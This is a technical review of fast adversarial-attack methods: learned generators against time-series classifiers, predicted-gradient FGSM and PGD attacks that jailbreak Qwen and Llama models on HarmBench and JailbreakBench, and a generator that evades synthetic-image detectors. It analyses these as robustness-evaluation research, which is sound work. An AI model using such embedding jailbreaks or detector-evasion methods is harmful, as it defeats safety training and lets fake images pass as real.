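*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) attacks classifiers for time series, which are ordered lists of measurements, such as a household's electricity use over a day. The target classifiers choose between two classes, so the generator learns to minimise their loss on the opposite label.

In training, the perturbation is δ = ε · tanh(G(x)). The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps δ within the budget and still lets gradients reach the generator. After training, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every value moves by the full ε, as in FGSM. The iterative version spends the budget over T steps:

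xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(G(xₜ))).

Training GENADA through all T steps would take a lot of memory, so Baronov and colleagues send gradients back through only the last three. They start with three-step attacks and add one step per epoch until they reach T, usually 5 or 15. GENADA is a semi-white-box attack because this training needs the target's gradients, although they call the setting black-box.

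The gradient baseline is iterative FGSM with ten steps. The test covered three datasets and three kinds of target network, with perturbation budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 after normalisation. The table shows the share of predictions each attack changed.

| Dataset and target | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | GENADA, one step | GENADA, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
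| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

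Iterative FGSM beat iterative GENADA in seven of the nine cases, even though the scoring favored GENADA. Each GENADA figure is the best result among several generator architectures, and an attacker would have to know in advance which one to use. The test sets contain only 150 to 370 series, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

The most striking exception is the LSTM, a recurrent network, on PowerCons. Iterative GENADA changed 67.4% of its predictions, while iterative FGSM changed only 11.3%, fewer than a single FGSM step did. GENADA's result shows that adversarial examples existed, so either iterative FGSM was badly run or the LSTM's gradients were a poor guide to them. Random restarts, a larger step or a different loss might have closed the gap, but Baronov and colleagues did not include PGD with restarts.

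Extra steps also remove much of GENADA's speed advantage. Its generators have architectures similar to those of the target models. If the networks are equally large and a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, iterative FGSM takes as long as 20 forward passes, 15-step GENADA as long as 15, and one-step GENADA as long as one. Baronov and colleagues report that both versions of GENADA were faster than the gradient attacks, but their comparison excludes training, which ran for up to 200 epochs.

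They also tried distillation, in which the generator learns to copy stored perturbations from iterative FGSM. It then needs no gradients from the target beyond those used to make the stored examples. They argue that a perfect copy can't be stronger than iterative FGSM, but one kind of generator beat it on two Strawberry targets. This is possible because an imperfect copy may succeed where the original fails.

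The theoretical argument is less convincing. It bounds part of the amortisation gap by a multiple of η², where η is the distance between the generator's perturbation and the best one, which would mean that small errors barely reduce the loss the attack achieves. But the bound requires the loss to be flat around the best perturbation, which often lies at the edge of the perturbation budget, where the loss is still rising. If the loss is linear, falling short by η reduces it in proportion to η rather than η².

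### What an extra step adds

Each PGD step measures the target's gradient at a new point, which helps explain why 20 steps were stronger than seven against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. PAR-AdvGAN and GENADA make no new measurements of the target during an attack. Their result after T steps depends only on the original image and the generator's weights, so the T steps are equivalent to one deeper generator that repeats the same layers. The extra depth may improve its perturbations, but it can only use information about the target that is already in its weights.

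GENADA allows the most direct comparison. Averaged over the nine cases, moving from one step to ten raised the gradient attack's success from 47.5% to 79.9%. Moving from one step to several raised GENADA's success from 70.8% to 73.7%, but excluding the LSTM on PowerCons, it fell by about three points. GENADA may have gained less partly because its iterative version is harder to train. That version also has the weakness that Jaeckle found in the original MI-FGSM. With five steps, for example, a value that moves up four times and down once ends at only three-fifths of the budget.

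PAR-AdvGAN's success rose by 17 points between its first and third steps, but its average perturbation also grew by 20%. A larger budget increased AdvGAN's perturbation by 22% and its success by 33 points without any extra steps. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore don't show how much of PAR-AdvGAN's gain came from the extra steps and how much from the larger perturbation. To find out, they would have to hold the perturbation size fixed and vary only the number of steps. In a transfer attack, even a small gain from extra steps would be better than what PGD gets from them, since Dong and colleagues found that additional plain gradient steps made transfer worse.

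Of the three generators, only AdvGNN takes steps that are clearly more effective than PGD's, and it computes a gradient at each one. A later experiment in Jaeckle's thesis also suggests that fresh information from the target helps. In that experiment, a graph network uses the gradients and images from a failed PGD run to propose a smaller region for the next run to search. This reduced the number of unsolved images by more than 70% compared with PGD using random restarts. A similar network that received nothing from the failed runs did not beat all the gradient attacks.

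## Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

AdvGAN and its successors learn to produce a perturbation, but a model can instead learn to predict the gradient, leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, by four researchers at Spotify, applies this idea to FGSM. The attack takes one step of size ε along the signs of the gradient, which it predicts from values the target network computes in its forward pass. Once the predictor is ready, the attack needs no backward pass, unlike free adversarial training and YOPO, which save time by reusing gradients. It must still run the target on every input and read its internal values.

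The attack targets language models, which turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. It changes those numbers slightly. Someone typing text into a chatbot can't make such changes, so the results are mainly useful for measuring robustness.

### A linear map from hidden state to gradient

Let S(x) be a score for how strongly the model favours an output that the attacker has chosen, and let g be its gradient with respect to the embeddings. Exact FGSM moves to x + ε · sign(g). The Spotify researchers replace g with

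ĝ = A · h(x) + b.

Here h(x) is a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. A is a table of coefficients and b is a list of offsets. Computing ĝ from h(x) takes one matrix multiplication.

To fit A and b, the researchers ran full forward and backward passes on training inputs and stored the hidden state and gradient at every token. They also took several FGSM steps from each input and stored the results so that the examples included perturbed inputs, and they gave later steps less weight. They scaled every gradient to length 1 because the attack needs only its direction.

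They then used ridge regression, which chooses A and b to minimise

Σᵢ wᵢ‖gᵢ − A · hᵢ − b‖² + λ · (sum of the squared coefficients),

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. The second term discourages large coefficients. With one hidden value, no offset and equal weights, the best coefficient is Σhᵢgᵢ / (Σhᵢ² + λ). Suppose two examples have hidden values of 1 and −1 and slopes of 0.8 and −0.6. Without the penalty the coefficient is 0.7, and with λ = 1, the value the researchers used, it is 0.47. With a hundred such pairs it would be 0.697, so the penalty matters mostly where there is little evidence. It also helps when several hidden values rise and fall together. Ordinary regression can give such values huge coefficients that cancel on the training examples but not on new inputs.

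The predicted attack was up to twelve times faster than FGSM because it skips the backward pass and also stops early, reading the hidden state at an intermediate layer and never running the layers above. Skipping the backward pass alone would make FGSM only two or three times faster, depending on whether the code also computes gradients for the weights. A twelvefold gain therefore implies that the attack ran only about a sixth to a quarter of the network.

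The early exit also limits what the predictor can learn. The true gradient depends on the layers that the attack skips. It also depends on later tokens, but these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token contains information only about that token and earlier ones.

### What the theory proves

The linear form comes from a result about extremely wide networks with random weights. As the width grows without limit, the hidden state H and the gradient G follow a joint Gaussian distribution across random draws of the weights. For jointly Gaussian quantities, the average of one given the other is linear:

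E[G | H] = μ_G + Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ (H − μ_H).

μ_H and μ_G are the averages of the hidden state and the gradient, Σ_HH is the covariance of the hidden state with itself, and Σ_GH is its covariance with the gradient. These give A = Σ_GH Σ_HH⁻¹ and b = μ_G − Aμ_H. The same A and b work for every input only if the averages and covariances don't change between inputs. The researchers prove that they don't change for networks whose first layer consists of sines and cosines with random coefficients. In these networks, shifting the input has the same effect as rotating the coefficients, which leaves their distribution unchanged.

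The first version of *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* calls the method exact in this setting, but the formula gives only the average gradient over all random networks with the same hidden state. The gradient of any one network can be far from that average. The formula would still give the correct average if the hidden state were unrelated to the gradient, but A would then be zero and every input would receive the same perturbation.

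A revised version clarifies that the averages are over random starting weights, not over inputs to one trained network, and that the required conditions may fail after training. It also gives an example in which the prediction is exact. A network with outputs cos x and sin x has slopes −sin x and cos x, so swapping the outputs and negating sin x gives the gradient. No comparable result is known for a trained language model, so evidence that the method works there has to come from experiments.

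### Results on three language models

The main test used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. An attack succeeds if the model complies. The researchers held out 320 requests for testing and, for each model, excluded those it answered without any attack. That left 309 for Qwen3-4B, 294 for Qwen2.5-3B and 280 for Llama-2-7B, all small models released between 2023 and 2025.

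| Model and attack | Exact: success rate | Exact: inputs per second | Exact: successes per second | Predicted: success rate | Predicted: inputs per second | Predicted: successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FGSM | 12.6% | 5.1 | 0.65 | 6.8% | 60.5 | 4.11 |
| Qwen3-4B, ten-step PGD | 35.6% | 0.5 | 0.18 | 3.9% | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, FGSM | 24.5% | 6.3 | 1.55 | 11.6% | 73.4 | 8.49 |
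| Qwen2.5-3B, ten-step PGD | 72.1% | 0.6 | 0.46 | 18.7% | 7.7 | 1.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, FGSM | 18.6% | 7.4 | 1.37 | 15.4% | 47.4 | 7.28 |
| Llama-2-7B, ten-step PGD | 49.3% | 0.7 | 0.36 | 15.4% | 4.9 | 0.75 |

On Qwen3-4B, exact FGSM broke 39 inputs and predicted FGSM broke 21, a 46% drop. But predicted FGSM processed nearly 1,100% more inputs per second, so successes per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11. This is the 532% gain in "throughput" reported in the abstract. The drop in broken inputs was smaller on Llama-2-7B, from 52 with exact FGSM to 43 with predicted FGSM.

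The two versions may not have had the same perturbation budget. The researchers chose the ε that gave the most successes per second with predicted gradients on separate data, and they note that exact FGSM had its own tuned settings. FGSM always moves by the full ε, so a different budget could change its success rate even if the gradient were equally good.

Attacks that change the text itself use predicted gradients only to find candidate changes, then use exact losses to choose among them. Their success rates stayed about the same, and successes per second roughly doubled.

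### Why extra steps help so little

With exact gradients on Qwen3-4B, PGD's success rate rose from 16.5% after two steps to 32.4% after five and 35.6% after ten. With predicted gradients, the rates were 6.5%, 6.5% and 3.9%. The researchers suggest that errors compound because a wrong step moves the input to a slightly wrong place, and the next prediction starts from the hidden state there. Predictions are also likely to get worse as the input moves further from the examples used to fit the predictor.

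The hidden state changes little between steps, so a sign predicted wrongly at one step is likely to be wrong again at the next, and the input value keeps moving the wrong way. Errors that were independent from step to step would do much less harm. If each predicted sign were independently right 61% of the time, then over ten steps an input value would move in the right direction 6.1 times and in the wrong direction 3.9 times on average, a net gain of 2.2 steps.

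Research on faster training faces the same problem. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Prediction with Control Variates in the Cheap-Forward Regime*, point out that averaging more predictions doesn't remove a systematic error. They compute exact gradients on a small batch and use predictions only to estimate how the gradient on a larger batch would differ, so that the systematic error cancels. *ADA-GP* (2023) alternates between predicted and exact gradients, because relying on predictions alone can severely reduce the trained network's accuracy. Predicted PGD doesn't use exact gradients to correct its predictions, as both of these methods do.

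The evidence that errors compound is still thin. Predicted PGD with ten steps did better than predicted FGSM on Qwen2.5-3B, and the two tied on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen3-4B, the drop from 21 broken inputs to 12 could be chance. The results show more reliably that extra predicted steps gain far less than extra exact ones. On all three models, ten-step predicted PGD took roughly as long per input as exact FGSM and had a lower success rate.

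### What successes per second rewards

Successes per second is the success rate multiplied by the number of inputs processed per second. This metric suits someone who needs many adversarial examples and doesn't mind which inputs they come from, but not someone measuring robust accuracy on a fixed set.

On Qwen3-4B, predicted FGSM processes all 309 inputs in about five seconds and breaks 21. Exact ten-step PGD takes about ten minutes and breaks 110. At 4.11 successes per second, predicted FGSM would take 27 seconds to break 110 inputs, but it would need about 1,600 inputs to do so. Running it again on the other 288 inputs wouldn't help, because it would produce the same perturbations. A tester who relied on predicted FGSM would report that the model resists 93% of attacks, when the PGD results show that the figure is at most 64%.

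Averaging over successes can also make a better attack look slower. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) compared attacks that estimate gradients by querying a model. An older attack averaged 1,735 queries per success and failed on 22.2% of images, while one of the new attacks averaged 1,781 and failed on 11.6%. On the images the older attack could break, the new one averaged only 1,214 queries. Its overall average was higher because it also broke harder images.

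A strong attack would probably also break most of the inputs that a weak attack breaks. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, ranked images by the smallest perturbation that fooled a classifier, once with FGSM and once with eight-step PGD. Across three networks and two datasets, the rank correlations were 0.84 to 0.95, where 1 means the same order. If language models behave similarly, predicted FGSM adds few successes to a test that already includes PGD. It could still save time as a first pass. Removing the 21 easy inputs before running PGD on Qwen3-4B would save about 42 seconds and add five, which shortens the ten-minute test by 6%.

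A curve of success against computation shows more than either number alone. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) summarises such curves in two ways, by the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate and by the average success gained per unit of computation. The two measures can disagree. Against one language model, neither of two attacks reached 50%, so the first measure couldn't separate them, but one attack gained seven times as much success per unit of computation as the other. In the results on Qwen3-4B, predicted FGSM has more than six times as many successes per second as any exact attack, but exact PGD reaches a 30% success rate in about a second per input, and none of the predicted attacks reaches it.

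The published speeds also cover only the time to generate the perturbation. A tester must then let the model answer and judge whether it complied. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records the compute used to find an attack separately from the compute used to produce outputs, because combining them can hide which attacks are efficient. If answering and judging take more than about 0.19 seconds per input on Qwen3-4B, the ranking changes, and exact FGSM produces more successes per second than predicted FGSM. Above about 0.45 seconds, exact ten-step PGD also outperforms predicted FGSM on this measure.

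Judging the answers can easily take more computation than the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues estimate that a forward pass takes two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Their eight-billion-parameter judge read about 2,000 tokens for each answer, or about 32 trillion operations per answer. By the same estimate, exact FGSM on a 100-token input to a four-billion-parameter model takes about 2.4 trillion operations.

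### Fast tests for ranking models

A weak test that makes models fail on few inputs can still be useful if it ranks the models correctly. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, found that tests using about a thousandth of the compute of a full set of attacks, including gradient attacks on embeddings, could predict how language models rank under the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

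Predicted gradients may be less suitable for comparing how robust models are. Exact FGSM and exact ten-step PGD both find Qwen2.5-3B the easiest of the three models to break, followed by Llama-2-7B. Predicted FGSM finds Llama-2-7B the easiest, followed by Qwen2.5-3B. The 3.8-point margin between them could be due to chance, but such errors are also to be expected because the predicted attack's success rate depends on the quality of the predictor as well as the model's robustness. A model whose gradients are hard to predict will therefore look safer than it is.

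*Evaluating the Evaluators* reports a similar risk for an image attack called VFGA. VFGA is very fast because it stops early, but it succeeds much less often on more complex models.

### A second benchmark

The problem is much clearer on JailbreakBench, another collection of harmful requests. Every attack using predicted gradients, including ten-step PGD, had a 0% success rate on Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, so a tester using only these attacks would have found no weakness in either model. Ten-step PGD with exact gradients had success rates of 30% on Qwen3-4B and 26% on Llama-2-7B.

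On Qwen2.5-3B, FGSM succeeded on 22.0% of inputs with exact gradients and 4.0% with predicted ones. The first version of *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* describes the predicted attacks on this model as matching the exact ones within the margin of error, but the error ranges of those two results don't overlap. By contrast, FGM, a relative of FGSM that steps along the gradient itself under a cap on the step's Euclidean length, succeeded on 8.0% with exact gradients and 22.0% with predicted ones. These percentages come from only 50 inputs, so 22.0% is 11 successes and 4.0% is two.

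To find out why prediction failed, the Spotify researchers mixed the two gradients:

g_mix = (1 − α) · ĝ + α · g.

At α = 0 the attack uses only the prediction, and at α = 1 only the exact gradient. On Llama-2-7B, α = 0.1 was enough to recover the 6% success rate of exact FGSM, and larger values brought no further gain. The researchers conclude that FGSM tolerates many wrong signs but collapses once the share of correct ones falls below some threshold. (The mixture is only a diagnostic, because it needs the backward pass that the method is meant to avoid.)

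Earlier work on images makes it plausible that FGSM can tolerate so many errors. Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest by coin flip, so about 60% were correct. One FGSM step still fooled a classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images. The Spotify researchers report sign agreement for only one configuration, FGM on Qwen2.5-3B, where the predicted gradients matched the exact signs 59% to 65% of the time.

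But the curve in the mixing test could also be flat because the exact gradient's entries were much larger than the prediction's. A 10% share of the exact gradient would then already determine most of the signs, and adding more would change little. It is unclear from the description of the test whether the researchers scaled the two to the same size. The sign agreement figures don't cover the two models on which prediction failed completely, so they can't show that those models were below a threshold.

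Agreement with the exact gradient predicts attack success poorly. On HarmBench, a predictor fitted to HarmBench examples got 61.0% of the gradient's signs right, and FGM using it succeeded on 12.6% of inputs. A predictor fitted to JailbreakBench examples got 59.4% right, and FGM using it succeeded on 20.7%. Exact FGM succeeded on 6.1%. This may be because exact FGM concentrates its step on the few tokens with the largest gradients, while a predictor fitted to gradients of length 1 at every token spreads the change more evenly. The settings also matter, since predicted FGM succeeded on only 3.4% of inputs in the main HarmBench test on the same model.

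### How many inputs repay the fit

In the revised version, fitting the predictor to HarmBench examples for FGM on Qwen2.5-3B took 259.7 seconds. Each attack then took about 0.12 seconds less than with an exact gradient, so the time saved would make up for the fitting time only after 2,113 inputs. The HarmBench test split has 320 inputs. Exact FGM could process the 294 inputs in the test in about 40 seconds, while fitting and using the predictor would take about 264 seconds.

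The predictor fitted to JailbreakBench examples breaks even after 1,280 inputs on that benchmark and 1,296 on HarmBench. Because it also worked on HarmBench, a tester could reuse one fit across several collections of requests for the same model and count all their inputs toward breaking even. A different model, attack objective or layer may require a new fit.

These figures appear to leave out the search for good settings. The researchers tried 156 combinations of exit layer, number of extra FGSM steps and weighting before they tuned the perturbation budget. Many of those trials could share stored gradients, so the search need not take 156 times as long as one fit. But a tester who repeats even part of it for a new model would need more inputs to break even.

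## Counting the training time: a generator tested on synthetic-image detectors

Attack generators take much longer to train than the gradient predictor took to fit. Most papers about them leave that time out, but *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, by Mohamed Awad and four colleagues, reports training times and break-even points for four targets.

Synthetic-image detectors label a picture as real or generated. The attacker slightly changes a generated image so that the detector labels it real. Awad and colleagues prepared 6,000 generated images from each of five sources (BigGAN, VQDM, VAR and two versions of Stable Diffusion). They trained a separate attack generator for each of the 20 pairs of detector and source, using 4,000 of the source's images for training and the other 2,000 for evaluation.

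GramNet, the smallest of the four detectors, looks for unusual textures. RINE and D3 build on CLIP, a large image encoder, and SPAI analyses an image's frequency spectrum. Without an attack, the four detectors caught 90.36% of the fakes on average.

The main baselines are MIG and MuMoDIG, two iterative attacks tuned for transfer. *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced MIG, which adds up its gradients with momentum, as MI-FGSM does, but averages the gradients at 20 points on the line from a black image to the current one at each step. With the original 25 steps, MIG computes 500 gradients per image. MuMoDIG follows multiple, more varied paths.

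### Strength against a known detector

The table shows the share of fakes that the detectors still caught when the attacker had full access to the detectors. Each figure is an average over the 20 pairs.

| Attack | Fakes still caught | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.36% | – |
| Generator | 0.71% | Penalty on average error |
| MIG | 1.56% | 16/255 per colour value |
| MuMoDIG | 0.35% | 16/255 per colour value |
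| PGD | 2.9% | 16/255 per colour value |

All four attacks nearly always work, and most of the differences between them come from a few pairs of detector and image source. More than half of MIG's failures come from GramNet on VAR images, where 17.6% of the fakes were still detected. D3, GramNet and SPAI detected none of the fakes after PGD. All of PGD's failures come from RINE, which still detected an average of 11.6%, so the generator's lead over PGD depends on that one detector.

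PGD may have been too weak there. Awad and colleagues don't give its steps, restarts or loss. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran ten-step PGD with the same cap against seven detectors, including RINE. They attacked both real and fake images and measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. AUROC fell to 0.00 on five detectors, 0.03 on a sixth and 0.05 on RINE, but RINE's rose to 0.07 when they doubled the budget. A larger budget should never make an attack weaker, so PGD probably wasn't finding the best perturbations on RINE. A loss based on the difference between the "real" and "fake" scores would have been worth trying.

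The limits on changing the images also differed. MIG, MuMoDIG and PGD could change each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, while the generator had no cap. Its training loss only penalised the root-mean-square error, a kind of average change. That error was 5.74 steps, compared with 7.23 for MIG and 5.74 for MuMoDIG, so by this measure the generator altered the images no more than MIG or MuMoDIG did. But changing only 1% of the values by 57 steps each, which a 16-step cap would forbid, gives the same error as changing every value by 5.74.

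Awad and colleagues don't report the generator's largest change. In their worst examples, it left small local marks, such as rings, over-bright patches and a dark spot below a dog's nose, while the iterative attacks spread noise over the whole picture. One would expect such local marks from an attack that sometimes exceeds the 16-step cap. Clipping the generator's output to the cap and recounting the detected fakes would have taken little computation and shown whether the attack relied on larger changes.

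The averages also hide large differences between detectors. Against RINE, the generator's error was 3.61 and MIG's was 10.22, but against GramNet the generator's was 6.38 and MIG's was 1.89. An attacker who cares about image quality would choose the generator for RINE and an iterative attack for GramNet.

### The break-even sums

Once trained, the generator needs 0.013 seconds per image, whichever detector it attacks. On D3, an epoch of training took 292 seconds, and training ran for 32.8 epochs on average, or 9,578 seconds in all. MIG took 15.78 seconds per image. The break-even point is the training time divided by the time saved per image:

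9,578 / (15.78 − 0.0132) = 608 images, rounded up.

On GramNet, training took 171 × 16.6 = 2,839 seconds and MIG took 0.37 seconds per image, so the same calculation gives a break-even point of 7,956 images. This is 13 times higher than on D3, even though training was more than three times faster.

| Detector | Training time | MIG, seconds per image | Break-even with MIG | MuMoDIG, seconds per image | Break-even with MuMoDIG |
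|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 2.7 hours | 15.78 | 608 | 5.55 | 1,730 |
| SPAI | 3.2 hours | 8.85 | 1,322 | 2.35 | 4,998 |
| RINE | 2.8 hours | 7.79 | 1,296 | 2.16 | 4,693 |
| GramNet | 47 minutes | 0.37 | 7,956 | 0.49 | 5,954 |

Each generator in the main test attacked 2,000 images. At that number, counting training, the generators took less time than MIG on three of the four detectors, but less than MuMoDIG only on D3. Over all 20 pairs, the generators took about 48 hours, MIG 91 and MuMoDIG 29. MuMoDIG also left fewer fakes detected, so it was both the strongest attack and the fastest overall in the study's own white-box test. Attacking D3 with a single fake would take 16 seconds with MIG and 2.7 hours with a generator that first had to be trained.

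Much of the training time goes into image quality. In a trial with the RINE detector and BigGAN images, with a light penalty on visible changes, the generator fooled the detector on nearly 99% of images by the third epoch. Later epochs mainly made the changes less visible. An attacker willing to accept more visible changes could stop after three epochs, which take 690 seconds on RINE. That would lower the break-even point to 89 images with MIG and 322 with MuMoDIG.

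The training times also exclude the time spent trying different penalties and network designs and producing the 4,000 fakes per source used for training. A tester can reuse the published settings but will still need the fakes.

### Why slow gradients favour the generator

Training needs one detector gradient per image in each epoch, plus the generator's own forward and backward pass. Let d be the time for one detector gradient, g the time for the generator's own work on a training image, E the number of epochs and k the number of gradients that the iterative attack computes per image. Training on 4,000 images then takes 4,000 × E × (g + d), and the iterative attack takes k × d per image. Leaving out the trained generator's 0.013 seconds, the break-even point is roughly

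N ≈ (4,000 × E / k) × (1 + g/d).

The generator's own work adds little to the training time if the detector's gradient is slow to compute, because g/d is then small. As the gradient gets faster, g/d grows, until most of the training time goes to the generator's own work, which the iterative attack doesn't do.

The published times allow a rough estimate of g and d. Dividing the time for an epoch by 4,000 gives 57.5 milliseconds per image for RINE and 73 for D3. Both use the same CLIP encoder, but D3 runs it twice, once on the image and once on a copy with its patches shuffled. If the second run accounts for the extra 15.5 milliseconds, the generator's own work takes about 42 milliseconds. GramNet's total is 42.75 milliseconds, which leaves less than one millisecond for its gradient.

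With k at 500, the formula gives about 620 images for D3, 1,300 for RINE and 7,600 for GramNet, close to the measured 608, 1,296 and 7,956. For SPAI it gives about 215, far below the measured 1,322. An epoch took twice as long on SPAI as on D3, yet MIG was faster on SPAI than on D3, so the code probably ran SPAI less efficiently in training than in the attack.

### A cheaper baseline

MIG's 500 gradients are meant to help its images transfer to other models, so an attacker with full access to the detector doesn't need most of them. In their *Supplementary Material for Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), Ma and colleagues cut the gradients per step from 20 to six. The attack then took about a third of the time, and its transfer success fell by only 1.9 points. If Awad and colleagues had saved as much time, the break-even point would have been about 1,800 images on D3 and 26,000 on GramNet.

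Awad and colleagues did not time PGD, which computes only one gradient per step. By the estimates above, ten steps would take about 0.31 seconds on D3, and the generator would break even after about 32,000 images. On GramNet, ten steps would take less than 0.01 seconds, which is faster than the trained generator, so the generator would never make up its training time. These figures are rough, especially for GramNet, where d is a small difference between two much larger numbers. They also assume that ten steps are enough. Eddoubi and colleagues found that ten steps were enough on most of their detectors, but they did not test D3, GramNet or SPAI.

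PGD matched or beat the generator on exactly those three detectors, so the published break-even points are probably far too low for a white-box test of them. RINE is the only detector on which the generator's extra strength might justify its training, unless a better version of PGD proves as strong there.

### One generator for several sources

An attacker can also spread the training time over more images by using the same generator on fakes from other sources. If the attacker trained only one generator per detector, each would attack 10,000 evaluation images, more than any break-even point in the table. The total time would drop from 48 hours to under 10, about a third of the 29 hours MuMoDIG takes.

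This works in most cases, according to Awad and colleagues. But when they tested D3 against attack generators that weren't trained on BigGAN images, the detector still caught 42.58% of BigGAN's fakes. Generators trained on VQDM images transferred best on average. The iterative attacks don't have this problem, because they compute a new perturbation for every image.

### Compression, blurring and resizing

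Websites often compress or resize uploaded images, which can damage a perturbation. Awad and colleagues therefore processed the attacked images in four ways and ran the same detectors again. The table gives the share of fakes the detectors still caught.

| Processing | No attack | Generator | MIG | MuMoDIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 75 | 55.07% | 32.15% | 0.46% | 2.78% |
| Blur | 86.08% | 59.24% | 25.37% | 37.09% |
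| Half size | 81.09% | 24.67% | 2.70% | 1.46% |
| Double size | 89.42% | 13.91% | 1.60% | 0.44% |

The iterative attacks were far more robust than the generator in every case. JPEG compression had almost no effect on MIG but made the generator's images much easier to detect.

GramNet distorts the JPEG results because compression alone cut its detection rate from 93.54% to 0.48%, so it misses almost every compressed fake, with or without an attack. On the other three detectors, the average detection rate is 73.3% without an attack, 42.8% with the generator, 0.6% with MIG and 3.7% with MuMoDIG. The iterative attacks therefore still evade detection more often than the generator does.

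Processing explains only part of the generator's weakness here. The 0.71% in the main test comes from generators attacking fakes from the source they had trained on. In the processing test, each generator attacked fakes from all five sources, so four-fifths of the combinations involved an unfamiliar source. Doubling the image size barely affects the detectors, yet they caught 13.91% of the generator's fakes afterwards. Much of that may be due to the unfamiliar sources. Awad and colleagues don't give a figure for the same mix of images without processing, which would separate the two effects.

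MIG's result is also the opposite of what early work would suggest. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80 to 90% of the adversarial examples from iterative attacks, and that images from FGSM survived better. They thought iterative attacks relied on subtler patterns, which are easier to destroy. When they printed adversarial images and photographed them, the classifier recovered the correct label for 5.1% of the FGSM images and 60.0% of those from the basic iterative method. These figures are for a budget of 16 and count only images that the classifier had confidently misclassified before printing. MIG's averaged gradients may produce patterns that depend less on exact pixel values. The detectors also differ from that classifier in that compression by itself makes them more likely to classify a fake as real, which helps the attacker.

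Results differ on other detectors, so MIG's 0.46% does not show that iterative attacks survive compression in general. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light compression slightly weakened gradient attacks on three detectors, while heavier compression harmed the detectors more than the attacks. In *TIGA* (2026), only 29.43% of PGD's images still passed as real after heavy compression, while images from an attack that makes its changes while generating the image held up well.

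### Detectors the attacker cannot see

The generator did worst against detectors other than the one under attack. These detectors still caught 67.96% of its fakes on average, compared with 45.8% for MIG and 51.1% for MuMoDIG. The result is unsurprising because both baselines were designed for this task, but this is the setting where an attacker would most want a fast tool.

After JPEG compression, the detectors catch 54.78% of fakes altered by the generator and 55.07% of fakes that nobody has attacked. Awad and colleagues describe the generator's lower figure after compression as an improvement in evasion, but its changes add almost nothing to the effect of compression alone. MIG's changes still lower the share by nearly nine points.

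Transfer depended strongly on which detector the generators were trained against and which they were tested on, which the averages don't show. GramNet caught 6.20% of fakes from unfamiliar sources when the generators were trained against RINE, while RINE caught 96.36% when they were trained against GramNet, about as many as without an attack. MIG and MuMoDIG transferred well in both directions between RINE and D3, which share an encoder. Similarly, Eddoubi and colleagues found that PGD images made against one CLIP-based detector fooled other CLIP-based detectors but barely affected two convolutional ones.

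Attacking several detectors at once reduces this dependence. Eddoubi and colleagues ran ten-step PGD against six detectors together and tested the images on the seventh. The seventh detector's AUROC fell by 55 to 98%, depending on which detector they held out, whereas every attack on a single detector had left at least one other almost unaffected. Tripling the number of steps added at most 4.6 points. Awad and colleagues did not train a generator against several detectors, although Baluja and Fischer had found in 2017 that this improved transfer. Such a generator would take longer to train, but every PGD step would also need a gradient from each detector, so the break-even point would not necessarily rise.

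### Defended and updated detectors

None of the four detectors was adversarially trained, and Awad and colleagues did not test defences that adapt to the attack or combine several detectors. Nearly every attack succeeds on undefended detectors, so speed and image quality are the main reasons to prefer one attack over another. Against adversarially trained detectors, PGD would need more steps and restarts, which would lower the break-even point. But the generator might miss many more of the adversarial examples that PGD finds, which would make its speed matter less.

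The study also used only 256-by-256-pixel images and did not cover watermarks or the processing that particular websites apply. It counted detections at a fixed threshold of 0.5, although an operator who expects attacks could choose a lower one and accept more false alarms.

Awad and colleagues also did not test what happens when a developer updates a detector. If the old generator stops working, the count towards the break-even point restarts at zero. A detector like GramNet would have to stay unchanged for about 6,000 attacked images before the generator saved any time over MuMoDIG. Jaeckle and Kumar adapted AdvGNN to a new network with 15 minutes of fine-tuning, and similar fine-tuning might work for generators like this one.
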